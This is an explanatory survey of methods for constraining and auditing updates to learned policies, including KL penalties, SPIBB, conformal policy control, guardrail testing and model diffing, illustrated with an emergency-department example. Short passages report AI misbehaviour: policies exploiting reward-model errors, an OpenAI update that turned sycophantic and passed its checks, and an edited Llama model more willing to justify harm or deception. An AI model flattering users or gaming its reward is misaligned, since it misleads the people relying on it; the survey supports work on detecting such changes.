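With three possible recommendations, a computer can calculate the KL divergence exactly. A language model has far too many possible replies, so developers estimate it from samples. For a sampled reply, let ρ be its probability under the new policy divided by its probability under the reference. There are three common estimates:

- k1 = log ρ
- k2 = ½(log ρ)²
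- k3 = log ρ + 1/ρ − 1

On average, k1 and k3 equal the true divergence, and k3 usually varies less. But training uses the gradient of the penalty, and a good estimate of the divergence can have the wrong gradient. Changing the policy changes both the value of log ρ and how often each reply is sampled, and automatic differentiation misses the second effect.

*On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* (Tang and Munos, 2025) shows that the gradient of k1 averages zero, so using k1 directly as a penalty adds noise without restraining the policy. The gradient of k2 is correct even though its value isn't. The gradient of k3 penalises divergence in the opposite direction, KL(reference ‖ new), which leads to a different policy. In the chest-pain example at β = 0.25, the probability of admission would be 0.81 instead of 0.93. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) combines the value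 of k3 with the gradient of k2 instead of choosing one estimator.

*A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) tested the estimators k1 and k3 on two language models learning maths. Developers can subtract the estimate from the reward or add it to the loss, the quantity that training reduces directly.

| Estimate | Where developers put it | Correct gradient? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
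| k1 | Reward | Yes | Stable, with the best scores |
| k1 | Loss | No | Often unstable |
| k3 | Reward | No | Partial or complete collapse |
| k3 | Loss | No | Stable, with lower scores |

The method in the last row is popular in current training software. At β = 0.05, one model scored 6% higher on maths and 19% higher on science questions with k1 in the reward than with this method. The other model scored 16% higher on maths and 4% higher on science questions.

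These errors affect how to interpret other experiments. Ackermann and colleagues used their software's standard estimate in the loss, so their KL baseline was probably weaker than it could have been. The equivalence between resets and a lower β also fails for the reversed penalty. In the chest-pain example, four updates at β = 1 would give admission a probability of 0.90, compared with 0.81 for one update at β = 0.25. Some of the advantage of resets may therefore come from how the penalty was implemented. The decline in the ARMOR experiments is harder to attribute to implementation, because Huang and colleagues saw it with both k2 and k3.

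### What the alternatives hold fixed

Methods for limiting drift differ mainly in what they try to keep the same.

| Method | What it holds fixed | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| KL penalty, fixed reference | Average closeness to the original policy's choices | Large changes in rare cases |
| KL penalty, moving reference | The size of each update | Drift over many updates |
| Replay of old cases | Behaviour on the stored cases | Changes on cases nobody stored |
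| Penalty on situations reached | How often each situation and action occurs | Harm from small changes |
| Ensemble of reward models | Nothing directly; it lowers rewards that are uncertain | Errors that all the models share |
| Training few parameters | Most of the model's parameters | Changed behaviour on any case |

Replay is the most direct method when the hospital knows what it wants to keep. InstructGPT's developers used a version of it, mixing text from the original training data into reinforcement learning to preserve performance on standard language tests. Replay can cover the patients with a torn aorta if someone thinks to include them, but stored answers go out of date when guidelines change.

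When one decision affects the next, it is important to penalise changes in the situations the policy reaches. Suppose a policy decides every hour whether to keep a patient under observation, and an update raises the probability of keeping the patient from 0.90 to 0.95. The KL divergence for each decision is only 0.017, but the average stay doubles from 10 hours to 20. The department fills up, and the policy faces conditions it rarely met before.

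*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) penalises this kind of change by comparing how often the two policies reach each situation and take each action in it. It uses the χ² divergence, which averages the squared ratio of new to old frequencies and subtracts 1, so large relative changes count heavily. For the patients with a torn aorta, the χ² divergence is about 80, or 0.08 averaged over everyone. This average is about a third of the χ² divergence of the β = 1 update for a chest-pain patient, whereas the average KL divergence is only about 4% of that update's KL divergence.

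In simulations of traffic, a pandemic and blood glucose control, and in a test with a language model, penalising changes in the situations a policy reaches led to higher true reward than penalising changes in its actions alone. The researchers could measure the true reward because they had defined it themselves. A hospital would also need a simulator or a trial to find out which situations a new policy leads to.

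Designers can train an ensemble of several reward models and lower the score where the models disagree. If three models score one treatment at 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1 and another at 0.2, 0.9 and 2.5, the second has the higher average (1.2 against 1.0), but subtracting one standard deviation leaves it at 0.24 and the first at 0.92. This discourages the policy from exploiting one model's error, but models trained on the same physicians' labels will often share the same mistakes, and the penalty is small where they agree. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024) considers ensembles of models that imitate people, and expresses reluctance to endorse them where catastrophe is possible unless there is a strong argument that they cover all the relevant possibilities.

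Training few parameters usually means freezing the original model and training small added components, called adapters. For a table of 4,096 by 4,096 parameters, a typical adapter might train 131,072 numbers instead of 16.8 million. Removing the adapter restores the old policy exactly, so a bad update is easy to reverse. But training few parameters can still change the policy a lot, since a single number added to the score for admission could change the recommendation for every patient. Zhu and colleagues trained their image generators through adapters and still needed the second penalty to control drift.

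### Choosing β when labels are noisy

Random label errors already weaken an update. If reviewers should prefer admission 73% of the time but 20% of their labels are reversed at random, the labels will favor it 64% of the time. The fitted score gap falls from 1 to 0.57, so at β = 1 the odds of admission rise by a factor of 1.8 instead of 2.7. With plenty of labels, raising β as well would make the policy more cautious than necessary.

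Having few labels is a better reason for a large β. With only ten labels, the standard error of that score gap is about 0.66. An error that large changes the odds of admission by a factor of 1.9 at β = 1 and by a factor of 14 at β = 0.25, because dividing by β magnifies the error along with the signal. Similarly, Laidlaw and colleagues prove that their own penalty can be weaker the more closely the learned reward follows the true one on the old policy's behaviour. The penalty should therefore be stronger when labels come from a small or unusual group of reviewers, even if those reviewers are consistent. If reviewers share a bias, a larger β only reduces how far each update moves in the wrong direction.

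Published values of β are a poor guide. Huang and colleagues found 0.1 too weak and 1.0 too strong, while Shah and colleagues got better results at 0.05 than at higher values. For summaries, Ackermann and colleagues searched between 0.03 and 0.10 with a fixed reference and between 0.2 and 0.4 with resets. None of these studies tuned β on labels from human experts.

The hospital could train candidates at several values of β and ask physicians who supplied no training labels to compare the candidates' recommendations. If several candidates do about equally well, it should choose the one with the largest β, which changes the policy least. It should also record each candidate's measured divergence, and repeat the comparison when the reviewers, the number of labels or the scale of the rewards changes.

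### What generalisation theory establishes

Tang, Chen and He (2026) prove in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* that, with high probability, the gap between a policy's measured and true performance is at most the sum of three errors.

The first is sampling error, which shrinks as developers test more cases. If every reply takes the same resources, developers get a tighter bound by testing one reply on each of many cases than by testing several replies on fewer cases.

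The second comes from using the reward model on outputs unlike its training data. It is at most

√(1 + χ²) × (the reward model's typical error on its training data)

where χ² measures how far the policy's cases and outputs are from that data. If the reward model learned from the reference policy's recommendations for chest-pain patients, the multiplier is 1.12 for the best policy at β = 1 and 2.08 at β = 0.25. A typical error of 0.1 could therefore become an average error of up to 0.21 under the weaker penalty.

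The third comes from clipping, which limits extreme values of log ρ so that a few replies don't dominate the estimated penalty. Clipping reduces sampling noise but changes the penalty, and more test data can't remove that change. Tang and colleagues derive a rule for balancing the two effects. At 95% confidence and with one reply per test case, the rule would clip the largest 19% of values for 1,000 cases and the largest 2% for 100,000.

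The theory supports two practical choices: keeping the policy close to the data that trained the reward model, and collecting new labels on what the policy now does. It doesn't give the hospital a number it can rely on, because preference labels don't reveal how far the reward model typically is from the true reward. It also doesn't specify how many labels to collect. The proof assumes a single true reward, so it doesn't address physicians who hold different standards. Its guarantee covers average performance across all patients, so a policy could satisfy it while failing nearly everyone with a torn aorta.

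## What guarantees can be placed on an update when mistakes are costly?

A KL penalty discourages large changes, but the hospital can't tell from choosing β = 1 how much worse its new policy could be. In safe policy improvement, the hospital states how much harm it would accept, and the method looks for the best update that can be shown from the data to be within that limit.

The usual condition is

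P( V(new policy) ≥ V(old policy) − ζ ) ≥ 1 − δ

V is a policy's value, the average total reward it earns, with later rewards counting for less. ζ is the largest drop in value that the hospital would accept, and δ is the highest probability of a larger drop that it would accept. Suppose the reward is 1 if a patient is well after 30 days and 0 otherwise, and the old policy's value is 0.90. With ζ = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, the method must produce a policy with a value of at least 0.89 for at least 95% of the datasets it might have received. Despite the name, the condition allows the new policy to be slightly worse than the old one. The 95% describes how reliably the method meets the condition, not how safe any one patient is.

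### Changing only what the records cover

Safe policy improvement with baseline bootstrapping (SPIBB) keeps the old policy wherever the data are thin. It works in four steps:

1. Count how often each action appears in the records for each situation.
2. If an action appears fewer than N times, leave its probability as it was.
3. Give the remaining probability to whichever well-recorded action has the best estimated value.
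4. Re-estimate the values, since a decision's value depends on the decisions that follow it, and repeat until the policy stops changing.

Suppose the old policy's records contain 1,000 chest-pain patients, of whom 200 were admitted, 500 observed and 300 discharged. With N = 250, admission has too few cases, so its probability stays at 0.2. If observation has a higher estimated value than discharge, its probability rises to 0.8 and discharge's falls to zero. With N = 400, only observation has enough cases, so the policy can't change.

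This rule would protect patients with a torn aorta, whose treatment an update could change with little effect on an average KL penalty. These patients are so rare that SPIBB would leave their recommendations unchanged, provided the policy's description of a patient distinguishes them from other patients with chest pain.

The difficulty is choosing N. A value large enough to guarantee the condition is

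N = 32·V_max² / (ζ²·(1 − γ)²) × log(8·S²·A² / δ)

where V_max is the largest possible value, S and A are the numbers of situations and actions, and γ is the discount factor, which sets how much later rewards count. The formula comes from Engelen, Pérez and Suilen (2025), in *Data-Efficient Safe Policy Improvement Using Parametric Structure*, although they print ζ without the square that the units require.

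Suppose the hospital distinguishes 100 situations, has three actions, sets δ = 0.05 and γ = 0.95, and accepts a drop of 5% of V_max. N is then about 84 million for each combination of situation and action. Even with γ = 0, so that only the immediate result of each decision counts, N is about 211,000. N is this large because the guarantee has to cover every combination at once and allow for errors that build up over many decisions. Halving ζ quadruples N. The formula gives an upper bound, so a smaller N may be enough, but probably not one that a single hospital could reach.

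Researchers therefore usually pick a convenient N and calculate the ζ that it guarantees. In the hospital's case, N = 200 gives a ζ of about 32 times V_max. If values run from −V_max to V_max, no policy could lose more than twice V_max, so the guarantee rules nothing out. Engelen and colleagues report a similar problem on Taxi, a standard simulated task, where N = 200 guarantees only that the loss is below about 2,895. All the losses in their experiments stayed within the guaranteed margins, but this is weak reassurance when the margins are so wide. In practice, SPIBB is a sensible rule for being cautious, though the ζ it guarantees is rarely useful.

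### Getting more from the same records

Developers can reach a given N sooner by pooling records from different situations. If a robot's motor fails with the same probability in every room, failures in one room are also evidence about the others. The developers don't need to know the probability, only that it's the same. Engelen and colleagues add this kind of pooling to SPIBB. In the hospital, if the probability of each result of admission were the same for two types of patient, 120 admissions of one type and 130 of the other would together reach N = 250.

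Engelen and colleagues also remove actions that can't be worth taking. If an action's best possible result is worse than what another choice can guarantee, no optimal policy would take it, so the method can rule it out without data.

In simulations, pooling cut the data needed by a factor of more than 100 on a grid-navigation task and on a game of rock-paper-scissors against a biased opponent. Removing actions cut the data needed about a hundredfold where it applied, but had no effect in three of the five environments. A more exact version of the removal step was impractical because one solver took six hours on a single combination of situation and action, and another had not finished after twelve.

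Pooling also spreads mistakes, because an unlucky estimate affects every situation that shares it. The worst runs lost more value than with ordinary SPIBB, though raising N from 200 to 1,000 reduced these losses in rock-paper-scissors. If the hospital pooled two types of patient who respond differently to admission, the guarantee wouldn't hold.

SPIBB also assumes that the old policy is safe to fall back on. Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen (2026), in *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*, drop that assumption by adding a shield, which removes dangerous actions before the policy can choose them. The developers have to specify which states are unsafe, which states are goals, and which transitions between states are possible. The method then puts an interval around the estimated probability of each transition. With n records, the interval extends on each side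 of the estimate by

√( log(2/δ_T) / (2n) )

where δ_T is the accepted chance that the interval misses the true probability. Next, the method assumes the worst probabilities within the intervals and calculates the risk of reaching an unsafe state before a goal. If an action's risk is above a threshold, the shield removes it from both the old policy and the new one.

Suppose 4 of 200 discharged patients, or 2%, deteriorated at home. With δ_T = 0.001, the interval extends 14 percentage points above the estimate, so the shield has to use a risk of about 16%. If the same 2% rate came from 20,000 discharges, the shield would use about 3.4%. When there are few records, a strict threshold would therefore rule out discharge even if discharge is safe.

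Galesloot and colleagues ran each method 1,000 times on four simulated tasks. Shielding helped most when data were scarce and improved the worst runs more than the average run. On the largest task, a version of Pacman with about 118,000 states, the worst 1% of shielded runs did better than the average unshielded run at every dataset size. The researchers set N to only 3 or 7, so the experiments provide no useful bound on ζ.

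The safety guarantee also doesn't cap the total risk across a series of decisions, because the shield checks each action on the assumption that the safest actions will follow and doesn't count risks the policy has already taken. A policy that takes a fresh 1% risk at each of ten decisions could pass every check with a 1% threshold and still reach an unsafe state nearly 10% of the time. If every available action's risk exceeds the threshold, the method allows the actions closest to it, so the limit doesn't hold.

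### Capping the new policy

Another approach is to train the new policy freely and then limit how far it can depart from the old one when it is in use. Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Policy Control*, do this with a cap, which they also call β, though it isn't the strength of a KL penalty. For each action, they take the smaller of two numbers: the new policy's probability, and β times the safe old policy's probability. They then divide by the total so that the probabilities add up to 1:

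π_β(a) = min( π_new(a), β·π_safe(a) ) / Z

Suppose the new policy recommends admission with probability 0.93, observation with 0.04 and discharge with 0.03, and the safe policy's probabilities are 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3. With β = 2, the cap for admission is 0.4, so its probability drops from 0.93 to 0.4. Observation and discharge are below their caps of 1.0 and 0.6, so they stay at 0.04 and 0.03. The three numbers now add up to 0.47, and dividing each by 0.47 to make them sum to 1 gives 0.85, 0.09 and 0.06.

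Admission therefore ends up about 4.3 times as likely as it was under the safe policy, so a developer who thought β = 2 would stop any recommendation from more than doubling in probability would be badly wrong. Even with β = 1, admission would have a probability of about 0.75, and the policy reverts fully to the safe one only when β falls to about 0.08.

Conformal Policy Control avoids this mistake by estimating the harm from the final, renormalised policy when it chooses β. The hospital first defines a loss, say 1 for a needless admission and 0 otherwise, and a limit α on the average loss, say 0.15. In the 1,000 records from the old policy, 60 of the 200 admissions were needless, so its average loss is 0.06.

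The method reweights these records to estimate how a different policy would have performed. If a candidate policy admits patients with probability 0.4 instead of 0.2, each past admission counts twice, and the estimated loss is 0.12. At β = 2, each past admission counts about 4.3 times, and the estimated loss is 0.26, well over the limit.

Prinster and colleagues start with the smallest β, raise it until the estimated loss first exceeds α, and use the last value that passed. Testing many values and choosing the largest that looks safe would favour those whose risk the data happen to understate. The estimate also includes an imaginary patient with the worst possible loss and a weight as large as any the policy might produce. In this example the search stops at a β of about 0.33, which gives admission a probability of 0.49. Without the imaginary patient, it would have stopped at 0.50.

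For a language model, nobody can calculate Z over all possible replies. Prinster and colleagues instead sample replies and randomly reject some so that the accepted ones follow the capped policy. This takes extra computation with each use, but developers can change α without retraining the model.

If the loss is never negative and never more than B, the average loss of the resulting policy is at most

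α + max(α, B − α)·ε

where ε is the average relative change in the chosen β when one calibration record replaces another. If ε is 0.01, the limit in the example rises from 0.15 to 0.1585. The proof needs a safe policy whose true average loss is at most α, and it needs the exact probabilities of the policies that produced the records. It also assumes that the mix of patients stays the same, and that an action possible under one policy is possible under the others. The exact weights in the proof are too expensive to compute, so the practical version uses approximations that the theorem doesn't cover.

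Exact probabilities are hard to get when the policy only advises. If physicians decide whom to admit after seeing the recommendation, the policy's 0.2 isn't the probability that a particular patient was admitted. Physicians would admit sicker patients more often, so the reweighted records would give the wrong risk for everyone else. The hospital could avoid this by randomizing some decisions in a trial, if that were ethical, or try to estimate the physicians' own probabilities.

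Prinster and colleagues tested the cap on two kinds of task. In one, a learner chose which records to collect next from datasets on robot arms, aircraft wings and healthcare use. An invented rule put some records off limits, and the cap kept violations near the 20% limit while prediction error still fell. In the other, a small language model designed sequences for a simulated problem that resembles protein engineering, with DPO updates between rounds. Without the cap, more than 80% of its designs were soon unusable. Limits somewhat above 60% gave slightly better designs than no limit, probably because the model wasted fewer attempts. This result is useful for design work, but a 60% failure rate would be unacceptable in a hospital.

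The paper also includes a test on medical questions, but that test doesn't use the cap. A related method removes doubtful claims from a language model's answers and keeps the share of false claims below a chosen level. None of these experiments used experts' preferences to set the limit.

### Asking about safety separately

Calculating a loss requires deciding what counts as a failure, which ordinary preference labels don't record. A reviewer who prefers one drive to another may be rewarding its speed, its safety or both, and the preferred drive may still be unsafe. In *Offline Safe Policy Optimization From Heterogeneous Feedback* (Gong, Varakantham and Kumar, 2026), raters compare two stretches of behaviour for how well they accomplish the task and separately mark each stretch as safe or unsafe.

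PreSa trains a policy on the comparisons in much the same way as DPO, but adds a constraint based on the safety labels. Relative to the average stretch, safe stretches should become more probable than they were under the reference policy, and unsafe ones less probable. PreSa uses these changes to predict each safety label, and the average probability it gives to the correct label has to stay above a set level. When the average falls below that level, training puts more weight on safety.

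Gong and colleagues collected feedback from real people on two simulated driving tasks. Raters who didn't know which method had produced each drive then judged the results. The page doesn't describe the raters as driving experts. The table gives the share of drives they considered safe.

| Feedback and training method | Intersection | U-turn | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| One overall preference | 80% | 73% | 77% |
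| Separate preference and safety labels (PreSa) | 87% | 83% | 85% |
| Separate reward and safety models (Safe RLHF, adapted) | 70% | 55% | 63% |

PreSa's drives also did better on the task, scoring 85% against 77%. But each method produced at most about 60 drives, so the gap is about five drives and could be chance. The separate labels are probably more useful for letting developers set a safety requirement that a high quality score can't offset.

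The requirement still isn't a guarantee about the finished policy. Gong and colleagues prove that accuracy on the safety labels carries over to new stretches of behaviour from the same source as the training data. The proof doesn't support their conclusion that a policy that looks safe on the data will remain safe in use, because a new policy can produce behaviour that the data don't contain. In a larger set of simulated tasks, where a program supplied the labels, PreSa met the cost limit more often than similar methods, but its average cost on a swimming task was nearly twice the limit.

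The hospital could, with little extra work, ask its physicians both which of two recommendations is better and whether each one is acceptable. If both are dangerous, the comparison still produces a winner, but the physicians' answers to the second question would reveal the problem.

### Testing that nothing important got worse

A single limit on average loss may be too crude when an update affects several important outcomes. The hospital might aim to reduce needless admissions while requiring that deaths and emergency returns don't increase. Technology companies use the term "guardrails" for measures that an update must not worsen.

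Testing guardrails gets harder when there are many candidate policies, because a few will look safe by luck. *SNPL* (Cho, Pop and colleagues, 2025) had 2,949 candidates and two guardrails, or 5,898 tests. A standard correction that keeps the total chance of error at 10% makes each confidence interval more than three times as wide as for a single test. The alternative is to choose a candidate using one part of the data and test it on the rest, but this leaves less data for each step.

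SNPL first makes a shortlist of candidate policies, adding random noise to their scores so that no single person's record has much influence on the selection. This lets it reuse the whole dataset to test the shortlist with only a modest correction. It then chooses the candidate with the best estimated result on the goal among those that pass every guardrail, or keeps the old policy if none passes.

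One test of SNPL used data from a randomised trial of text messages at a large technology company. The aim was to keep more users without increasing the cost of messages by more than 50%, and the test required evidence that retention had not fallen. In repeated samples from about 13,000 records, SNPL improved the rate of finding an acceptable new policy by up to 300% over other methods, and the average gain by up to 150%. This is the most realistic evidence of the group because the outcomes were measured in real users, although a bad text message does much less harm than a wrong discharge.

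Guardrails protect only against harms that someone thought to measure. OpenAI's checks before its sycophantic update included no test for sycophancy, so the update could have passed even a stricter statistical test of the same measures.

### Keeping the old decision when unsure

An update is easier to approve if it leaves uncertain cases alone. *Policy Learning with Abstention* (Sawarni, Jin and colleagues, 2026) trains a policy that can decline to choose between two treatments. The method finds the policy that looks best in the data and others that look nearly as good. Where these policies disagree, the evidence is inconclusive, and the final policy may abstain. A small bonus for abstaining controls how often it does so. The researchers then replace every abstention with the old policy's decision.

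They test the result on data that they didn't use for training, and accept it only if

estimated improvement − z × (standard deviation / √n) > 0

Here n is the number of test cases and z sets the confidence level. The method tries several bonuses, usually from the boldest policy to the most cautious, and accepts the first that passes.

Abstaining helps because the two policies have the same value on patients they treat the same way. Suppose a new policy improves outcomes by an average of 2 percentage points over 1,000 test patients, and the difference per patient has a standard deviation of 0.3. With five bonuses and an overall error rate of 5%, z is 2.33, so the lower limit is −0.2 points and the update fails. If the policy achieved the same improvement by changing decisions for only a quarter of patients, the standard deviation would fall to about 0.15. The lower limit would then rise to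 0.9 points, and the update would pass.

In more than 2,000 runs on synthetic data, the method kept the rate of accepting a worse policy at or below 5%. With about 1,000 samples or more, it gave the largest and most frequent improvements. With 500 or fewer, testing only the policy that looked best worked better. The method currently handles only two treatments, so it would need to be extended to choose among admission, observation and discharge.

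### Staying near what experts have done

The methods above mostly limit a policy after or during an update from stored data. When developers collect preferences while the policy is learning, they also have to limit what it tries. *Fine-tuning Behavioral Cloning Policies with Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Macuglia, Friedrich and Ramponi, 2025) uses demonstrations to set that limit. Its algorithm, BRIDGE, first copies the expert's demonstrated behaviour. It then builds a confidence set around the copy, a collection of policies that contains the expert's with high probability, and collects preferences only on policies in that set.

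BRIDGE measures distance by comparing the probabilities of whole sequences of situations and actions, using the Hellinger distance. For a single decision with probabilities p and q, one common version of this distance is

√( 1 − Σ √(p(a)·q(a)) )

The Hellinger distance between two policies is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they have no actions in common. A policy that recommends admission with probability 0.40 is 0.16 from the hospital's reference policy, and one that recommends it with probability 0.93 is 0.58 away. A radius of 0.2 around the reference policy would allow the first policy and exclude the second.

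The radius shrinks roughly in proportion to one over the square root of the number of demonstrations, so quadrupling the demonstrations roughly halves it. In two small discrete tasks and two simulated control tasks, BRIDGE lost less reward while learning than copying alone or preference learning without the demonstrations.

As with SPIBB, the formula needs far more data than a hospital would have. With 100 situations, three actions and a million demonstrations of a single decision each, the radius is still at least about 3, which is larger than the distance between any two policies. Macuglia and colleagues found that the choice of radius matters, because a set that is too large hardly restricts learning and one that is too small can exclude the best policy.

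The theory also assumes that the demonstrator's policy is the best one available. If physician B supplied most of the demonstrations, the set would narrow to policies that admit patients about as readily as B does, and later preferences from the other physicians might not move the policy far enough from B's. The method is therefore better suited to learning a skill that experts perform well than to correcting a habit they share.

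### What the guarantees leave out

Most of these guarantees depend on a measured outcome or loss. When the only measure is an expert's label, the guarantee applies to the labels. Suppose the physicians who check recommendations miss 40% of the unsafe ones because they share an outdated idea of which patients can go home. If they mark 3% of recommendations as unsafe, 5% are actually unsafe. Conformal Policy Control with a limit of 3% could approve this policy, and more labels from the same physicians would make the 3% estimate more precise without correcting it.

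Biased labels can also block a good update. In the heart-failure example, counting each override as a loss gives the correct recommendation a loss rate of 70%. A method guaranteed to keep this loss low would stop recommending the drug, and the guarantee would still be mathematically sound.

A limit on average loss can hide harm to a small group, just as an average KL divergence can. The hospital could set a separate limit for patients with a torn aorta, but it would need enough of their records to test that limit.

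Repeated updates also weaken the guarantee. If the hospital updates its policy every month and compares each version with the previous one, a ζ of 1 percentage point allows a total fall of 12 points in a year. If each update uses δ = 0.05 and fresh, independent data, the chance that at least one exceeds its allowed loss could be as high as 46%. Comparing every version with a fixed baseline prevents the allowed losses from adding up. Dividing δ by 12 keeps the chance that any update in the year exceeds its limit to at most 5%.

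Finally, a test with no failures provides less reassurance than it seems to. A policy that fails in 1% of cases has about a 5% chance (0.99³⁰⁰) of getting through 300 independent cases without a failure. So such a result shows only that the failure rate is below about 1%, at 95% confidence. After n cases without a failure, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is about 3/n (the "rule of three"). Showing that failures are rarer than 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 cases without one, and 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000.

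These figures hold only if reviewers notice every failure. If they notice only half, the true failure rate could be about 2% even with no failures recorded in 300 cases. Even 300 patients with a torn aorta would be hard to find, since the hospital would see that many only among about 300,000 patients with chest pain. It would probably have to pool records with other hospitals and check that a policy tested on their patients works equally well on its own patients.

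## How can people see what an update has changed?

Statistical tests can miss harms that nobody thought to measure, so before approving an update, a physician would also want to know what the new policy does differently. A policy simple enough to read helps, but the physician mainly needs to understand the change, which can be hard to see even in a readable policy.

Suppose the hospital's policy is a decision tree, a series of questions about the patient that ends in a recommendation. Retraining the tree on new labels may produce different questions in a different order. The physician then has to check the whole tree again, even if the old and new trees recommend the same thing for nearly every patient. Changing a single number can affect more patients. If a rule that applied from age 65 now applies from 55, every patient between those ages may get a new recommendation.

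Simmons, Barnett and colleagues (2024), in *Minimising changes to audit when updating decision trees*, cut down the rereading by training the new tree to minimise

misclassified cases + α × (nodes in the tree) + β × (nodes that are new)

A node is a question or a final answer. At each question, the method either keeps the old version or regrows everything below it, whichever gives the lower total. On six public datasets, a penalty of β = 1 reduced accuracy by only a fraction of a percentage point compared with full retraining. But the penalty counts nodes, so switching one final answer from observation to discharge adds the same amount whether it affects three patients or three thousand.

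Reviewers who see only the cases they corrected can miss that an update has made a policy worse. In *Assessing Policy Updates* (Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat, 2025), 280 people without special expertise corrected a simulated agent that collected coloured balls and avoided lava. After each round, the software proposed whichever of several ready-made policies agreed best with the corrections, and this sometimes made the agent worse. Some participants compared the old and new policies on the board they had just corrected, and others on the board where the two policies' scores differed most. When an update was harmful across 18 test boards, the first group chose the better policy 42.0% of the time and the second group 72.7%.

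The software needed the true scores to find that board, and a hospital wouldn't have them. The software could still show physicians the patients whose recommendations changed most.

### Turning a policy into rules

People can correct a rule in a readable policy directly instead of collecting enough labels to retrain the policy. Developers can convert a neural network into a readable decision tree by running the network, recording what it does in each situation, and fitting a tree to the records.

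In *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning*, Ringer and Tokic (2026) start with trees of up to 1,024 final answers, which are too big to follow. Their software counts how often each node is used, removes the least-used nodes, and runs the policy again. It keeps a removal only if the average return (the total reward per run) stays above a set limit, and it logs each accepted removal with its measured effect. On a simulated spacecraft landing, the full tree earned 90% of the network's return and a tree with 32 final answers earned 78%. Returns varied a lot between runs, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

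People can audit these edits afterwards, but the software chooses them. Its rule for choosing them would be dangerous in an emergency department, where the branch for a torn aorta would be among the least used. If the reward is 1 for a patient who is well after 30 days, harming every patient with a torn aorta would lower the average reward by at most 0.001, so the limit on return probably wouldn't protect that branch.

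Baugh, Dickens and Russo (2025), in *Neural DNF-MT*, design the network so that people can edit it as a set of rules:

1. The network takes in facts that are true or false. One layer combines them with "and", and the next combines the results with "or" to choose an action.
2. After training, software removes connections that don't affect the policy's behaviour. For a policy that always chooses one action, it then rounds each remaining weight to 6, −6 or 0, meaning that a condition must be true, must be false or doesn't matter.
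3. The software writes the result as a logic program. In one small corridor task, the whole program was "go left in square 1, otherwise go right".
4. A person edits the program, and the software converts it back into network weights.

The researchers tested this on an agent that had learned to open three doors and walk to a goal. They changed the task so that the agent had to operate the goal like a door instead of stepping onto it, and rewrote the rules by hand. The edited policy finished in the fewest possible steps without retraining, while an ordinary network trained on the original task failed. But only 25 of 32 training runs produced working rules, and the rules referred to features created during training, with names like "a_5", so an editor has to work out what each feature means before changing a rule that uses it.

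*SemTree* (Gao, Ding and Sun, 2026) avoids invented features by using questions written in ordinary language. Each node holds a question with criteria for answering yes, no or unknown, and a language model answers it. In one example from the paper, an online listing for a seaweed calcium supplement promised to increase height. The advertising rule bans such claims unless they concern minors' development. SemTree missed the violation because the language model had answered, with a probability of 0.51, that the claim concerned minors, although the listing mentioned none. A reviewer can find this error in the path through the tree, correct the answer, mark the relevant words and rerun the rule. The correction can also become training data for the language model.

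Such repairs raised SemTree's accuracy from 82.0% to 86.2% on a test with 77 kinds of customer-service query. About two thirds of the gain came from adjusting the score needed for a "yes". The rest came from rewording 14 questions and retraining on 83 corrected answers.

The table compares readable policies with less readable alternatives. The first three rows come from Ringer and Tokic's trees before pruning, the fourth from Neural DNF-MT and the last from SemTree.

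| Task | Readable policy | Less readable alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pole (return) | 488 | 500 (network) |
| Landing a spacecraft (return) | 233 | 149 (network) |
| Walking on two legs (return) | 1,815 | 3,917 (network) |
| Blackjack (games won) | 40.8% | 42.8% (network) |
| Deciding whether a written rule applies (accuracy) | 67.7% | 68.2% (same language model, asked directly) |

Making the policy readable lowers performance slightly on the simple tasks and a lot on walking. In blackjack, much of the drop came from the rounding step, which gives weak conditions the same weight as strong ones.

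SemTree's results also show that reading a policy can reveal little about an update's effects. Adding one round of new questions to the tree for written rules raised accuracy by 3.3 percentage points on 8,276 cases. The update corrected 975 decisions and introduced 701 new errors. A reviewer could read and approve every new question without finding those errors.

A tree can behave differently without any edit if a different language model answers its questions. When Gao and colleagues ran a tree built for one model with another, accuracy was 47.9%, compared with 64.4% for a tree built on the second model's own answers. On one question, the first model answered yes in 199 of 5,243 cases and the second in 2,156.

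### Comparing policies that nobody can read

Large networks don't reduce to a short list of rules, so developers have to compare what the old and new versions do. Researchers call this model diffing. A simple method for language models works like this:

1. Give both versions the same prompts.
2. Ask another language model to describe how each pair of answers differs.
3. Group similar differences and summarise each group in a sentence.
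4. Check the sentences against answers to new prompts.

*Simple LLM Baselines Are Competitive for Model Diffing* (Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues, 2026) compares this simple method with one that uses internal features. The feature method passes both versions' answers through a third model, breaks that model's internal activity into recognisable features, and looks for features that are more common in one version's answers. The two methods were about equally good at finding differences that held up on new prompts, but the simple method's descriptions were more general. For example, when one version used more tables, the simple method's description mentioned tables, while the feature method's mentioned the vertical bars and hyphens used to draw them.

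That example came from two versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a small Google model. Tables appeared in 0.7% of the stable version's answers and 13.9% of the preview version's. The share with typeset equations rose from 5.2% to 11.1%. Counts like these are more useful to an approver than the description alone because they show how large the change is.

Comparing the internals of a model before and after an update can produce false alarms. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, warns that some methods classify a feature as new when training has only changed how the model represents it.

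Descriptions of behaviour can be wrong too, so Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues (2026) test them blind in *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models*. A language model reads a proposed description and a new answer, without knowing which version wrote the answer, and scores how well the answer fits each version. The researchers keep only descriptions that separate the versions better than chance, after correcting for testing many descriptions at once.

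Researchers compared a Llama model before and after ten edits to its stored facts. A fixed benchmark of yes-or-no questions had shown almost no change in the model's attitudes, but the comparison showed that the edited model drifted into unrelated politics, often about Albania or the Soviet Union, and was more willing to justify harm or deception. One of the edits involved Albania's capital, so the researchers think the political drift was spillover from the edits.

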